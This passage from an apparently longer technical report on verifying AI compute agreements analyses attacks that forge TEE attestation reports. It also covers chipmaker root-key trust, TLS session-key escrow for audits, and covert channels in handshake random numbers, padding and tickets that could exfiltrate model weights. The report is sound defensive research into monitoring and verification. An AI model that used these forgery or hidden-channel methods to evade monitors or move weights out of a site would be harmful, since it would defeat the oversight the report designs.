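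In compute verification, the prover houses the machines, so the verifier would be relying on the good behaviour of the party it suspects. The prover has the strongest motive to open the servers, may have owned them for years before the agreement began, and can practise on identical machines elsewhere.

### Keys recovered with a $1,000 device

A processor that runs a confidential virtual machine encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which sit in slots on the server's main board. Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded this encrypted traffic on recent Intel and AMD servers in *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025 and published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their recording equipment cost under $1,000 with second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

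The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

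The consequences differ between the three chipmakers. On an Intel server with the highest trust rating, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. With it, they could sign any report on any computer. According to the forum analysis *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report they forged with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

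On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. For compute verification, this is nearly as bad as losing the attestation key, because the approved software would sign its log of the site's work with the same kind of key that they recovered. A prover who had that key could omit entries from the log without being detected.

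Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Normally, approved software inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's report and encrypts its traffic to that same GPU, and the CPU's report verifies that software. If the CPU's report is forged, no trusted software remains to check which GPU the other report came from. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. At the example site, a prover could similarly train a secret model on unprotected GPUs while a few genuine ones elsewhere supplied the reports.

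Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access to the hardware. The prover starts with both, which an intruder in a data centre would rarely manage to get.

### What the chipmakers fixed, and what they did not

Intel kept physical attacks of this type out of scope in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025). For the same reason, AMD planned no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both positions are consistent with the companies' products, which protect tenants of a well-guarded building. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now, partly because the stronger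 encryption was slower.

A second physical attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not check whether data is current. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. On AMD servers, they could interfere with protected machines. Earlier attacks on this type of memory used bulky equipment that slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. According to KU Leuven, an earlier device that some of the same researchers built for the older DDR4 memory cost less than 50 euros.

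Several other attacks need only software, so a guard beside the server would not see them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (2026) all forge reports by misdirecting data on the connections inside AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) extracts the secret from which a first-generation chip derives all its attestation keys.

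| Attack | Made public | Physical access | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | October 2025 | Yes | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| Schlüter and colleagues | 2026 | No | Forged AMD reports; access to protected memory |
| Giersfeld and colleagues | May 2026 | No | Forged AMD reports; debug mode on a protected machine |
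| Shen and Qin | May 2026 | No | Root secret of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |
| *Mior* | September 2026 | No | Forged AMD reports; access to protected memory |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | September 2026 | Yes | Forged Intel reports; interference with AMD virtual machines |

Chipmakers do treat defending against software attacks as their responsibility. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware that fixes one flaw exploitable by software, released for its main server processors in November and December 2025. A machine's attestation report shows its firmware version, so a verifier can refuse reports from machines without the fix. AMD also accepted BreakFAST as within scope and issued an advisory. But the researchers had told AMD about that flaw on 26 September 2025 and published on 12 May 2026. A few people therefore knew of it for more than seven months before verifiers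 could, and an intelligence service that found such a flaw itself would not disclose it at all.

The attack by Shen and Qin is harder to repair because it defeats the mechanism that makes repairs visible. AMD's chips derive a different key for each firmware version by hashing a root secret *R* repeatedly. In simplified form, the secret for version *v*, between 0 and 255, is

*S*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*R*),

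where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function *H*. Version 20 therefore gets the hash of version 21's secret. Someone who breaks version 20 cannot run the hash backwards to reach version 21, so an update restores trust. Someone who holds *R* can compute the secret for every version, including ones that AMD has yet to release.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw that was already public. But the remedy for that flaw was to refuse reports from old firmware, which doesn't protect a verifier from a prover who has the root secret and can sign reports that list the newest firmware version. The result covers only the first processor generation with this feature, so an agreement could exclude those chips. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced mitigations for a different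 flaw, reported by Shen, even though AMD considers that attack physical and outside its threat model.

### How far back a stolen key reaches

A forged report carries a valid signature, made with the same key as a genuine one. The verifier's random number proves that someone signed the report after the challenge went out, but anyone with the key could have done so.

Suppose the verifier learns on 20 June that the prover has extracted the key of one server. The verifier already holds that server's reports from May, so the prover can't alter them now. But they may have been false when they arrived, because the prover could have extracted the key before then, and nothing in the reports shows when it did. The prover can remove the recording device once it has the key, so a search of the server in June would probably find nothing. The verifier therefore has to discount every report since it was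 last sure that nobody could have tampered with the server. If the prover bought the server before the agreement, the verifier may never have been sure of that.

An unkeyed hash from the network edge stays reliable for longer than a hardware attestation, because no stolen key can weaken the hashes already in the verifier's archive.

If the attestation key were stolen, an auditor could still replay an answer listed in the log and match it to the traffic that crossed the tap. But the auditor could no longer be sure that the log was complete, because the prover could use the key to produce a shorter log that is just as consistent. Evidence of completeness is the log's main advantage over taps and replay, and the verifier would have no substitute for it.

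Firmware updates limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. According to Sakurai, these keys change with every security update, so the verifier could demand an update when the agreement starts and then refuse older keys. A prover who had stolen keys earlier would have to steal them again in a monitored building, but the update would not help if the prover had the root secret.

### Tying a report to one machine

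If the verifier checks only that a report comes from a genuine processor, the prover can extract one key in a laboratory far from the site and use it to sign reports for every server. At the example site, which has eight GPUs per server, hidden training on 5,000 GPUs would occupy 625 servers, and the prover could sign reports for all of them with that key.

Sakurai's remedy uses the unique number that each processor includes in its attestation report. The owner of the machines signs a certificate for each number, and the verifier compares the certificate with the report. A report from a machine without a certificate then fails, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's key. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers cloud companies a key that identifies them as the operator.

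All three schemes assume an honest owner, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can touch the organisation's own machines. Under an agreement, inspectors from both sides would have to issue the certificates after seeing each processor in its server. They would also have to record which GPUs belong with which processor, because the certificate covers only the CPU.

Better connection protocols alone have not solved the problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine TLS with attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from tricking a client that had verified a legitimate server into sending its data to a malicious one. Sakurai suggests that checking the processor's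 number could help here too.

With registered machines, the prover would need 625 thefts inside the building instead of one outside it. If each theft carried an independent 1 per cent risk of discovery, the chance of being caught at least once would be

1 − 0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 99.8 per cent.

That would discourage a covert adversary, but the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the prover could disguise tampering as repairs. At the failure rate used earlier, technicians at the example site would attend to about 48 failures a day. If the prover staged those failures on the 625 servers it wanted, it would reach them all in about two weeks. The physical work is quick. Schneier's post describes *TEE.fail* as a three-minute attack, while the forum analysis puts it at about 15 minutes. Inspectors would have to accompany every repair, or treat each repaired server as unverified until it had new keys.

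Tamper protection would make this easier. A sealed case can show that somebody has opened it, and a stronger design, such as the one in the FlexHEG proposal, erases its secrets when that happens. Proponents of hardware-based verification argue that a case only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, not withstand every attack. This is the right standard for an opponent who cannot risk exposure. But someone has to inspect the seals often, and a software-only attack leaves them intact.

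### Who holds the root key

Guards and seals protect the verifier from the prover's technicians, but not from the company that made the chip. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a user has to trust that AMD built no back door into the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its key service issues authentic certificates. Sakurai adds that the maker knows each chip's attestation key, or the secret behind it, because it has to certify that key. An insider at the chip maker could therefore produce valid reports for a machine without going near it.

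Suppose the example site is in the United States and China is the verifier. The site's GPU reports trace back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and its CPU reports to Intel's or AMD's. Under the worst-case assumption that a government acts together with all its domestic companies, these makers are part of the prover. They could certify a key that exists only in software, or add the hash of altered firmware to the list of approved versions. China could not tell the resulting reports from genuine ones.

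If the same machines were at a site in China and the United States were the verifier, American inspectors might find NVIDIA's signature persuasive, but the Chinese operator would worry that the chips contain a function that leaks its secrets. With Chinese accelerators, the two countries' concerns would be reversed. A root key held in one country therefore helps that country verify others much more than it helps others verify that country, and an agreement between equals needs verification in both directions.

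A chipmaker that signed false certificates for its government would risk losing its foreign customers if it were caught, which might deter wholesale forgery. But a few false certificates for a few hundred servers would be hard to discover. A future chip could generate its own key pair in front of inspectors from both sides, who would record the public key. The maker would then no longer have to vouch for the key, though the inspectors would still need to know that the chip had no hidden way of leaking the private key.

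### Proving that a chip has no hidden function

This problem arose earlier in nuclear arms control. An inspector needs a radiation detector to confirm that a sealed object is a warhead, but the detector's full reading would reveal the warhead's design. The two sides therefore need an instrument that shows only yes or no. The owner has to believe that the instrument keeps no other record, and the inspector has to believe that the owner has not rigged it to show yes.

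Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for this purpose. The network taps' designers say these efforts failed with anything more complex than extremely simple purpose-built chips, and one review found no accepted method of proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. AI chips are far more complex than the chips on which those efforts failed, and they depend on firmware that the maker updates regularly.

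Inspecting the inside of a chip cannot reliably rule out tampering either. In one demonstration, researchers added a hidden function by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon in some transistors. The change added no circuits, left the layout intact, and was very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

In the Oxford study *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined the opportunities for sabotage from a chip's design to its manufacture, and the known countermeasures. They found that no single technique protects well enough. They propose several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral authorities would do the checks, and chipmakers would share data with them in ways that protect trade secrets. The plan is meant to make trust measurable over time. They don't claim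 that anyone can now certify an AI chip as free of hidden functions, and their plan needs cooperation from an industry they describe as opaque.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on TEEs, assumes that any adequate examination destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a sample. By the formula used for stored hashes, if a maker had altered one in a thousand of the example site's GPUs, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000, or 3 per cent of the site, for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If the maker had altered every chip, one would be enough, provided that the examiner recognised the alteration. Sampling can therefore make it risky to alter a large share of the chips, but only if the microscope can reveal the alteration, and the silicon experiment suggests that it could miss enough to be a concern.

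### Do the two sides need a chip they both trust?

The designers of the network taps think the field should largely stop pursuing chips that two rival states could both trust. They see the nuclear record as a warning, and point out that hardening even a communications component for one country's own agencies takes years. Their system uses cross-checks through passive splitters instead of a mutually trusted chip, and it can be added to existing data centres.

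The other side wants evidence that is hard to get from network taps. The American think tank IFP suggests that developers could use verification hardware to prove that a model passed particular safety tests or that its training included particular safeguards. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne gives the example of proving, without revealing a model's weights, that it reasons in human-readable text. Hardware can also keep the complete log that a verifier would need to catch brief secret use of a declared model.

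The taps' designers reply that their auditing environment can also be used to answer questions about models. It can run any program the parties approve, and old records can be re-examined later with better software, so a prover would have to hide its work from tools that do not yet exist. This is a strong answer for work that left a record. For other work, the designers rely on memory tests and on accounting for the site's capacity, which would not reliably expose a single server that the prover misused for an hour.

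Supporters of hardware evidence can also point out that taps need guarding, and that parties who can secure a building well enough for taps might be able to secure its servers as well. Securing the servers is a larger task, because a perimeter has a limited number of openings, while the example site has 12,500 servers with removable memory modules. But protecting the attestation keys would be a much smaller step at a site already guarded to the standard that taps require than at an ordinary data centre.

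The guards do not remove two weaknesses, undisclosed software flaws and the maker's root key. Both allow forgery without a visible act at the site, and the attacks of 2026 make the first a practical concern. The taps' designers therefore have the better case against resting an agreement between rival states on attestation. Their advice to neglect trusted hardware is less convincing, because hardware can be useful alongside other evidence even if nobody fully trusts it. A prover that forged its logs would have to keep them consistent with the tapped traffic, the replayed answers, the batch sizes inferred from replay and the power drawn, all of which are checked with equipment that the chipmaker does not control.

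The disagreement is partly about where to spend money first. IFP recommends a dedicated, publicly backed research programme for verification hardware that publishes its results. The taps' designers would have engineers work on wardens and memory tests that can use parts on sale today. An agreement signed before chips with built-in metering are in wide use would have to rely on today's TEEs, whose makers exclude physical tampering by the owner from the attacks they promise to stop.

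## Encrypted traffic and stored session keys

A tap at the network edge doesn't require trust in any chipmaker, but its evidence is of little use unless an auditor can read what it hashed. If the tap hashes ciphertext, a matching record shows only that those encrypted bytes crossed the link. What else the auditor needs depends on where incoming requests are decrypted and where replies are encrypted.

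| Where encryption ends | What the tap hashes | What an audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tap | Readable data | The record |
| At the operator's server behind the tap | Ciphertext | The record and a key that the operator can store |
| Inside a TEE behind the tap | Ciphertext | The record and a key that the operator never has |

### Is traffic at the edge readable?

The two main papers on network taps share a lead author but disagree about whether traffic is readable at the data centre's boundary. In the research note on taps, Cankaya says a customer's TLS connection usually ends at one of the provider's front-end sites, far from the data centre, so traffic at the boundary is often readable. In the other paper, Cankaya and colleagues assume it arrives as ciphertext, because modern operators also encrypt traffic between their own sites.

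The cloud companies' documents support the second view. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* confirms that customers' connections end at front ends around the world, but Google then encrypts the request again, using its own system, ALTS, before sending it to the service that will handle it. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* states that Amazon encrypts all data on its global network before the data leaves a secured facility, and AWS (2025) extends this to traffic between data centres in the same area. According to Microsoft's *Double encryption*, all traffic leaving a Microsoft data centre is encrypted too. But Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* notes that private circuits from a customer's premises into its cloud are not encrypted unless the customer arranges it.

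Encryption now also covers more of the traffic inside data centres. Google (2017) said that ALTS encryption was optional for traffic that stayed within a site Google controlled. By 2025, ALTS encrypted all traffic by default. These documents describe general-purpose clouds, and a site built for a single AI company may work differently, but a verifier should plan for encrypted traffic at the boundary.

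Microsoft and Amazon encrypt whole links between network devices. This encryption ends at the device where the fibre enters the building, so a tap only has to sit just behind that device to receive the traffic with this layer removed. The tap has to be there anyway, because link encryption usually hides the packet headers that the warden must rewrite. ALTS and TLS encrypt individual connections as far as a server, so the operator has to either put a decrypting gateway in front of the tap or keep the keys.

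The advantage of hashing ciphertext is that the verifier's hash processor never handles readable conversations, so a malicious processor has none to steal. The verifier also cannot identify short texts by guessing them and comparing hashes, because the same text gives different ciphertext under every key. Encryption replaces the salt that hashes of readable data would need, but it creates the same difficulty as a salt if the prover can choose the random numbers it uses.

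### A key's path from handshake to audit

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) specifies how two computers agree on keys. It replaced the earlier standard, RFC 8446, in July 2026 but kept the version number and the basic procedure (RFC Editor, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026).

Real connections use elliptic curves. The same steps work with small whole numbers if both ends calculate powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 23:

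1. The client, which may be a customer's browser or one of the operator's front ends, picks a secret *a* = 6. It sends 5⁶, which leaves a remainder of 8, along with a random number. The 8 is called its key share.
2. The server picks a secret *b* = 15 and replies with its own random number and its key share, 5¹⁵, which leaves 19.
3. Each end raises the other's share to the power of its own secret. The server calculates 8¹⁵ and the client 19⁶, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but, with numbers of realistic size, cannot work out the shared secret.
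4. Both ends derive keys from the shared secret and a hash of the messages so far. Everything after the server's key share is encrypted.
5. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the handshake and a closing code that would expose any change to the earlier messages. The client answers with a closing code of its own.
6. Both ends derive one key for each direction and begin to send data. The tap hashes this ciphertext, and it has already hashed the handshake, which travels as payload like everything else.
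7. Normally the server now erases *b*. Under session-key escrow, it stores *b* with the record of the connection.
8. Months later, the verifier challenges one of the hashes. The prover gives the auditing environment the ciphertext, the handshake and *b* = 15.
9. The environment checks the ciphertext and handshake against the stored hashes. It calculates 5¹⁵, confirms that this gives the 19 in the captured handshake, repeats steps 3 to 6 and decrypts the data.

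The prover doesn't have to store the ciphertext. Encrypting the same text with the same keys gives the same result, so the prover can keep the readable records and recreate the ciphertext on demand if it also logs how the server split the text into pieces.

Busy connections have to change keys periodically. With AES-GCM, the most common cipher, one key may encrypt about 24 million full-size pieces of data, each 16 kilobytes. If the example site sent its 40 GB a second over 1,000 connections, each would reach that limit in just under three hours. Each new key is derived from the previous one by hashing, so the single stored secret is still enough to decrypt the whole connection.

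The secrets take up very little space. Cankaya assumes 10,000 requests a second for a site of 100,000 GPUs. If each request opened its own connection, the site would handle about 315 billion connections a year. At 32 bytes each, their secrets would take up 10 terabytes. Keeping the handshakes as well, at perhaps 4 kilobytes each, would add about 1.3 petabytes, or 0.1 per cent of the unfavourable estimate for a year's records.

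### Does a hash of ciphertext fix the text?

A hash of the ciphertext fixes the plaintext only if the key is also fixed. AES-GCM allows a sender to prepare a ciphertext that decrypts without error under two keys, giving a different text under each.

AES-GCM attaches a tag to each piece of ciphertext, and the receiver rejects the piece if the tag is wrong. In simplified form, the tag for two blocks of ciphertext is

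*T* = *E* + *C*₁*H*² + *C*₂*H*,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the blocks, and *E* and *H* are numbers that depend on the key. Take remainders after division by 11, and suppose that one key gives *H* = 2 and *E* = 1 while another gives *H* = 3 and *E* = 5. A sender who wants *C*₁ = 4 needs a *C*₂ that gives the same tag under both keys:

1 + 16 + 2*C*₂ = 5 + 36 + 3*C*₂, so *C*₂ = −24, which leaves 9.

Both keys then give a tag of 2. The real cipher uses 128-bit blocks and an extra term for the length, but the sender still only has to solve one simple equation. Cryptographers say that such a cipher is not key-committing.

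This weakness has affected Facebook's encrypted messenger, which lets people report abusive messages using message franking, a method for proving to Facebook what the sender sent. In 2018 Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed that a sender could prepare one encrypted attachment that decrypted to different pictures under two keys. The recipient saw an abusive picture, while the report to Facebook contained a harmless one.

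A prover could try the same with a stolen model. It would send a file that its accomplice decrypts with one key, then later give the auditing environment a second key that decrypts the file to something innocent. The prover has to prepare this before the ciphertext leaves. Once the tap has hashed an honestly encrypted piece, finding a second key that fits its tag would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Each block can hold chosen text under only one of the two keys and looks like random noise under the other. Both versions therefore contain noise, which must sit where software ignores it, such as in an unused part of an image file. An ordinary chat answer has hardly any such places, and exact replay checks every token. The trick mainly threatens file transfers and other traffic that nobody can replay.

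The check in step 9 removes the threat even there. If the prover claimed *b* = 10 in the small example, the environment would calculate 5¹⁰, get 9 instead of 19, and reject the claim. On P-256, the curve that every compliant TLS 1.3 program must support, each key share belongs to exactly one secret, so the two captured key shares determine the shared secret. The shared secret and the rest of the handshake determine the keys, and the keys and ciphertext determine the text.

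Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover store session keys, but the verifier cannot check a session key alone against the captured handshake. The prover could instead store the server's secret *b*, which is no larger and can be checked against the handshake. If a company's own protocol lacks a suitable handshake, the prover could commit to each key by sending the verifier a hash of it when the connection opens.

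### Resumed connections and post-quantum handshakes

A client that returns to the same server can skip part of the handshake. At the end of the first connection, the server gives the client a ticket that identifies a secret both ends derived from that connection. The next connection starts from this secret and may also use new key shares. If it doesn't, the captured handshake contains no public value that directly determines the shared secret.

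The client proves that it knows the secret from the earlier connection by sending a binder, a code calculated from that secret and the opening message. Rescorla requires that the functions behind the binder be collision-resistant, so nobody can feasibly find two secrets that give the same binder. An auditor can therefore check a claimed secret against the binder without decrypting the earlier connection.

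Post-quantum handshakes, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, need a different check. In ML-KEM, the American standard, the client sends a public key. The server draws a random value, uses it to produce a shared secret, and sends that secret back in encrypted form. The server has no secret *b* for this part of the handshake, so it has to store the random value instead. The auditor can then use that value to repeat the calculation and compare the result with the message the server sent. Google Cloud already supports ML-KEM combined with an elliptic curve inside ALTS, so an audit of such a connection would need both checks.

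| Handshake | What the prover stores | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Full, elliptic curve | The server's secret | The server's key share |
| Resumed, with new key shares | The server's secret and the older secret | The key share and the binder |
| Resumed, without new key shares | The older secret | The binder |
| Post-quantum combined with elliptic curve | The server's secret and its random value | The key share and the encrypted secret |

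These checks apply where the prover runs the server. When a machine on the site opens the connection, it is the client and has to store the client's secrets. The parties could avoid most of the complications by forbidding session resumption on tapped links, where the extra time for a full handshake matters little.

### Who should keep the keys

The simplest arrangement is for the prover to store the session keys, since it already keeps the readable records. The prover might claim to have lost the key to a connection it doesn't want inspected, so the agreement would have to count a missing key as a failed challenge, just as it would a missing record.

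A third party could hold copies of the keys instead. The evidence would then remain available if the prover claimed to have lost its keys or left the agreement. But the third party could read any traffic it recorded, and two rival states would have to trust it not to. They could reduce this risk by splitting each key into two random-looking shares held by different custodians. Combining the shares with XOR would restore the key, but one share alone would reveal nothing about it.

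Depositing a session secret only helps keep it available. It does not make the evidence any more likely to be true, because the prover cannot invent another secret that fits the captured handshake. Deposits are also hard to reconcile with the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even when encrypted.

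The third arrangement makes the stored keys usable only for audits. When a connection opens, the server encrypts the connection's secret with the auditing environment's public key and stores only the result, so a thief who copies the store cannot read the secrets. But the environment's private key can decrypt every stored secret, so the two parties' devices should each hold part of it, and neither should be able to decrypt anything alone. The prover would still keep the encrypted secrets on its own disks. This combination seems the best of the three, although the environment has to be secure before the first key is stored.

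Companies already keep or share keys to inspect their own traffic. Banks, for example, monitor traffic between their internal servers for fraud and malware. With older versions of TLS, they could give the monitoring equipment a copy of the server's permanent key. TLS 1.3 ended that by requiring temporary keys. The American standards agency NIST responded with a practice guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, based on working demonstrations. In one approach, servers export the key of each session to the monitoring equipment. In another, a server reuses a key share for a limited period, so the equipment needs only one secret for many connections.

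The 2026 version of TLS 1.3 forbids reusing key shares between connections, which rules out the second approach for compliant software, but exporting keys remains possible. NIST's demonstrations are good evidence that storing session keys at scale is practical. They do not address servers that hand over false keys, because a bank's monitoring team, for example, has no reason to suspect its own servers of doing so.

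### What stored keys put at risk

TLS 1.3 normally provides forward secrecy, so someone who steals a server's long-term key cannot decrypt its earlier traffic. This protection depends on both ends erasing their temporary secrets. Rescorla warns that keeping them "creates additional long-term keys that must be protected".

Storing session keys adds risk even though the prover already stores the conversations themselves, because the keys are far easier to carry away. Even compressed, a year's records fill about 13 petabytes, or more than 450 large drives, while the 10 terabytes of keys would fit on one. An intelligence agency that had recorded the encrypted traffic on its way to the building could use that one drive to read a year of it. Post-quantum encryption would not help, since the thief would already have the keys.

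If the front end is far from the data centre, stolen site keys decrypt only the traffic between the front end and the building. That traffic runs over the operator's own network, which is harder to record than the public internet. The operator can also limit the damage by deleting secrets after an agreed period. Keeping them for a month instead of a year means a thief gets a twelfth as many, but the verifier can no longer re-examine older traffic with better tools.

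The handshake also gives the prover new ways to send hidden messages. The server's random number is 32 bytes long, and nothing stops a dishonest server from filling it with stolen data. At 10,000 new connections a second, that is

10,000 × 256 bits ≈ 2.6 Mbit/s,

enough to export a 1-terabyte model in 36 days. The warden can't replace these numbers as it does the ones in packet headers, because the closing codes would expose the change and the connection would fail.

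The easiest remedy is to reduce the number of handshakes. If the site's front ends kept 1,000 connections open and renewed each once a day, the same field would carry only 3 bits a second. The parties could also have the two on-site devices supply the random numbers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the devices as the source of the encryption keys too, since a prover who chooses keys freely can also hide messages in them.

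Keys need more care than port numbers, because the verifier's device would learn any key it helped to generate in the ordinary way. The mathematics of key shares makes it possible to avoid this. Suppose the prover's server picks a secret, 9, and commits to its share, 5⁹, which leaves 11. The verifier's device then sends a random number, 6, and the server must use the sum, 15, as its secret *b*. To check this, the verifier calculates 5⁶, which leaves 8, and multiplies it by 11. The product, 88, leaves 19, which is the share that the server should send. A match confirms that the server did not choose its share, but the verifier knows neither 9 nor 15 and so cannot decrypt the connection.

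Tickets and padding need rules as well. A ticket can be up to 65,535 bytes long, and only the server that issued it can interpret its contents, so a prover could fill it with anything. TLS also allows the sender to pad each piece of data with zeros. By choosing a padding length from 0 to 255 bytes, a prover could encode 8 bits per piece, or 1.6 Gbit/s if the example site sent 200 million pieces a second. An auditor who decrypts the data can see the padding, so under a fixed rule, such as padding every piece to the same length, any deviation would be a violation that ordinary sampling can find.

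### When only the TEE has the key

Some services promise that not even the operator can read a request. In these services, the client encrypts its request for software inside a TEE, and the handshake secret exists only in protected memory. Asad and Grunseid describe how, on current NVIDIA hardware, the GPU also does not release its session keys until the attestation checks succeed. When the connection ends, the software erases the handshake secret. Cankaya points out that neither the operator nor the chipmaker can then recover it.

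Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and Apple's other devices, is the best-known example. In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request travels as follows:

1. The device obtains attestations from a group of Apple's servers, along with their public keys.
2. It checks that each server runs software listed in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. It refuses to send data to any other server.
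3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
4. Apple's load balancers choose one of the servers without being able to read the request.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer for the device and deletes both.

Apple's staff cannot log into these servers to read users' data, and the software has no general-purpose logging. This gives users strong protection, but it also means that when a verifier challenges a hash, the operator has no record or key to produce. An honest operator would therefore fail every challenge, and a dishonest one could give the same explanation for failing.

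An agreement could not simply exempt such services. If one of them produced 1 per cent of the example site's output, that would be 3.2 Gbit/s of ciphertext that nobody can open, enough to carry a 1-terabyte model out of the site in 42 minutes. To keep unexplained traffic within 5 kbit/s, the exempt share would have to stay below about one part in 60 million. A dishonest operator could exploit the exemption without breaking the TEE, by running a fake version of the service for an accomplice whose software skips the attestation check.

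The same difficulty can arise on internal networks. Cankaya found in April 2026 that most leading AI systems still sent data between chips unencrypted, including those built on Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips, though NVIDIA is moving towards encryption. Encryption between servers is already common. AWS lists its main NVIDIA and Trainium machines among those whose network hardware encrypts traffic automatically, but only within a customer's private network and not when the traffic passes through a load balancer. Reading encrypted traffic tapped from these links would require help from whoever controls the network cards. Where an AI company rents its machines, the cloud company controls the cards, so both firms would have to take part in key escrow.

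### Ways to open traffic that ends in a TEE

The software inside the TEE can read the traffic, so it could check each conversation against agreed rules and report only the findings, as with the signed log of work. The customer's text would never leave protected memory. But the verifier would depend entirely on attestation, so a prover who could forge an attestation report could also forge the findings.

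Attested key release requires less of the TEE. The approved software encrypts each connection's secret for the auditing environment and writes it to disk before sending any data, so the secret survives a crash. The environment can use the secret only after proving, through its own attestation, that it runs the agreed audit program. The operator never sees the key. The environment could follow the design in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for letting outsiders examine a model's internal workings. That design combines confidential computing with a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave.

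The advantage of key release over audit code is that the auditor checks the released secret against the captured handshake, so a compromised TEE cannot pass off a false text as the real one. At worst, it can withhold secrets, which counts as a failed challenge, or leak them. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the chipmaker to know that the text is accurate, but customers still have to trust the chipmaker for their privacy.

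Under this arrangement, Apple could no longer promise those customers that a request becomes unreadable once the server has answered it. Because the software is public, users could at least see that it stores keys and for whom, and decide whether to accept this.

An intercepting tap would require no change to the server. It sits between the client and the server, acts as each one to the other, and decrypts everything that passes. Cankaya mentions this as a possible workaround that adds complexity and some overhead. According to Rescorla, the device needs a certificate that the client will accept and must generate its own random numbers. Rescorla adds that it creates two separate connections, and that the security analysis of TLS applies only to each connection separately.

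A client that requires attestation will reject an intercepting tap, because the tap cannot prove that its key belongs to the approved TEE. To allow interception, software on customers' devices would have to accept the tap as a legitimate endpoint. The tap would then read every conversation, which defeats the purpose of the TEE. Interception makes sense only where the client is the operator's own front end, and there the operator can store the session keys instead.

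An auditor can perform the same check from the client's side if a customer reveals the client's secret *a*. Inspectors could pose as customers and later reveal the secrets from their own conversations, which would confirm that the service handles ordinary requests as declared. Business customers could agree in their contracts to do the same for a random sample of their conversations. But anyone receiving hidden messages is an accomplice and will refuse, which proves nothing if every customer is allowed to refuse. If disclosure were compulsory, the operator would have to make millions of customers keep secrets that their browsers now erase within minutes.

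Finally, whoever holds the key could prove a statement about the encrypted text without revealing the key or the text. In 2022 Grubbs, Arun and colleagues built such a system, which they called zero-knowledge middleboxes, for company and school networks. A user's computer proves that an encrypted request for a website's address does not ask for a blocked site. Because AES-GCM does not commit to a key, the proof also has to cover part of the TLS handshake. The network's equipment took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the user's computer took several seconds to make one.

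An AI answer of 6,000 tokens, with each token packaged in 200 bytes, comes to 1.2 megabytes, thousands of times the size of a request for an address. Proof systems have become faster since 2022, and the operator could put the tokens into fewer packets, but an audit would also have to connect this proof to one about the model. With a TEE, the software inside would still have to make the proof, since nothing else on the site has the key. The proof's advantage over key release is that the text never leaves the TEE.

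Attested key release looks like the most practical option for an agreement in the next few years. It uses existing hardware, and the captured handshake guards against the forged attestations that undermine audit code. Nobody has demonstrated it together with a network tap, and a government that distrusts the other side's chips may not want the privacy of its citizens' conversations to depend on them.

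### What sizes and timing reveal

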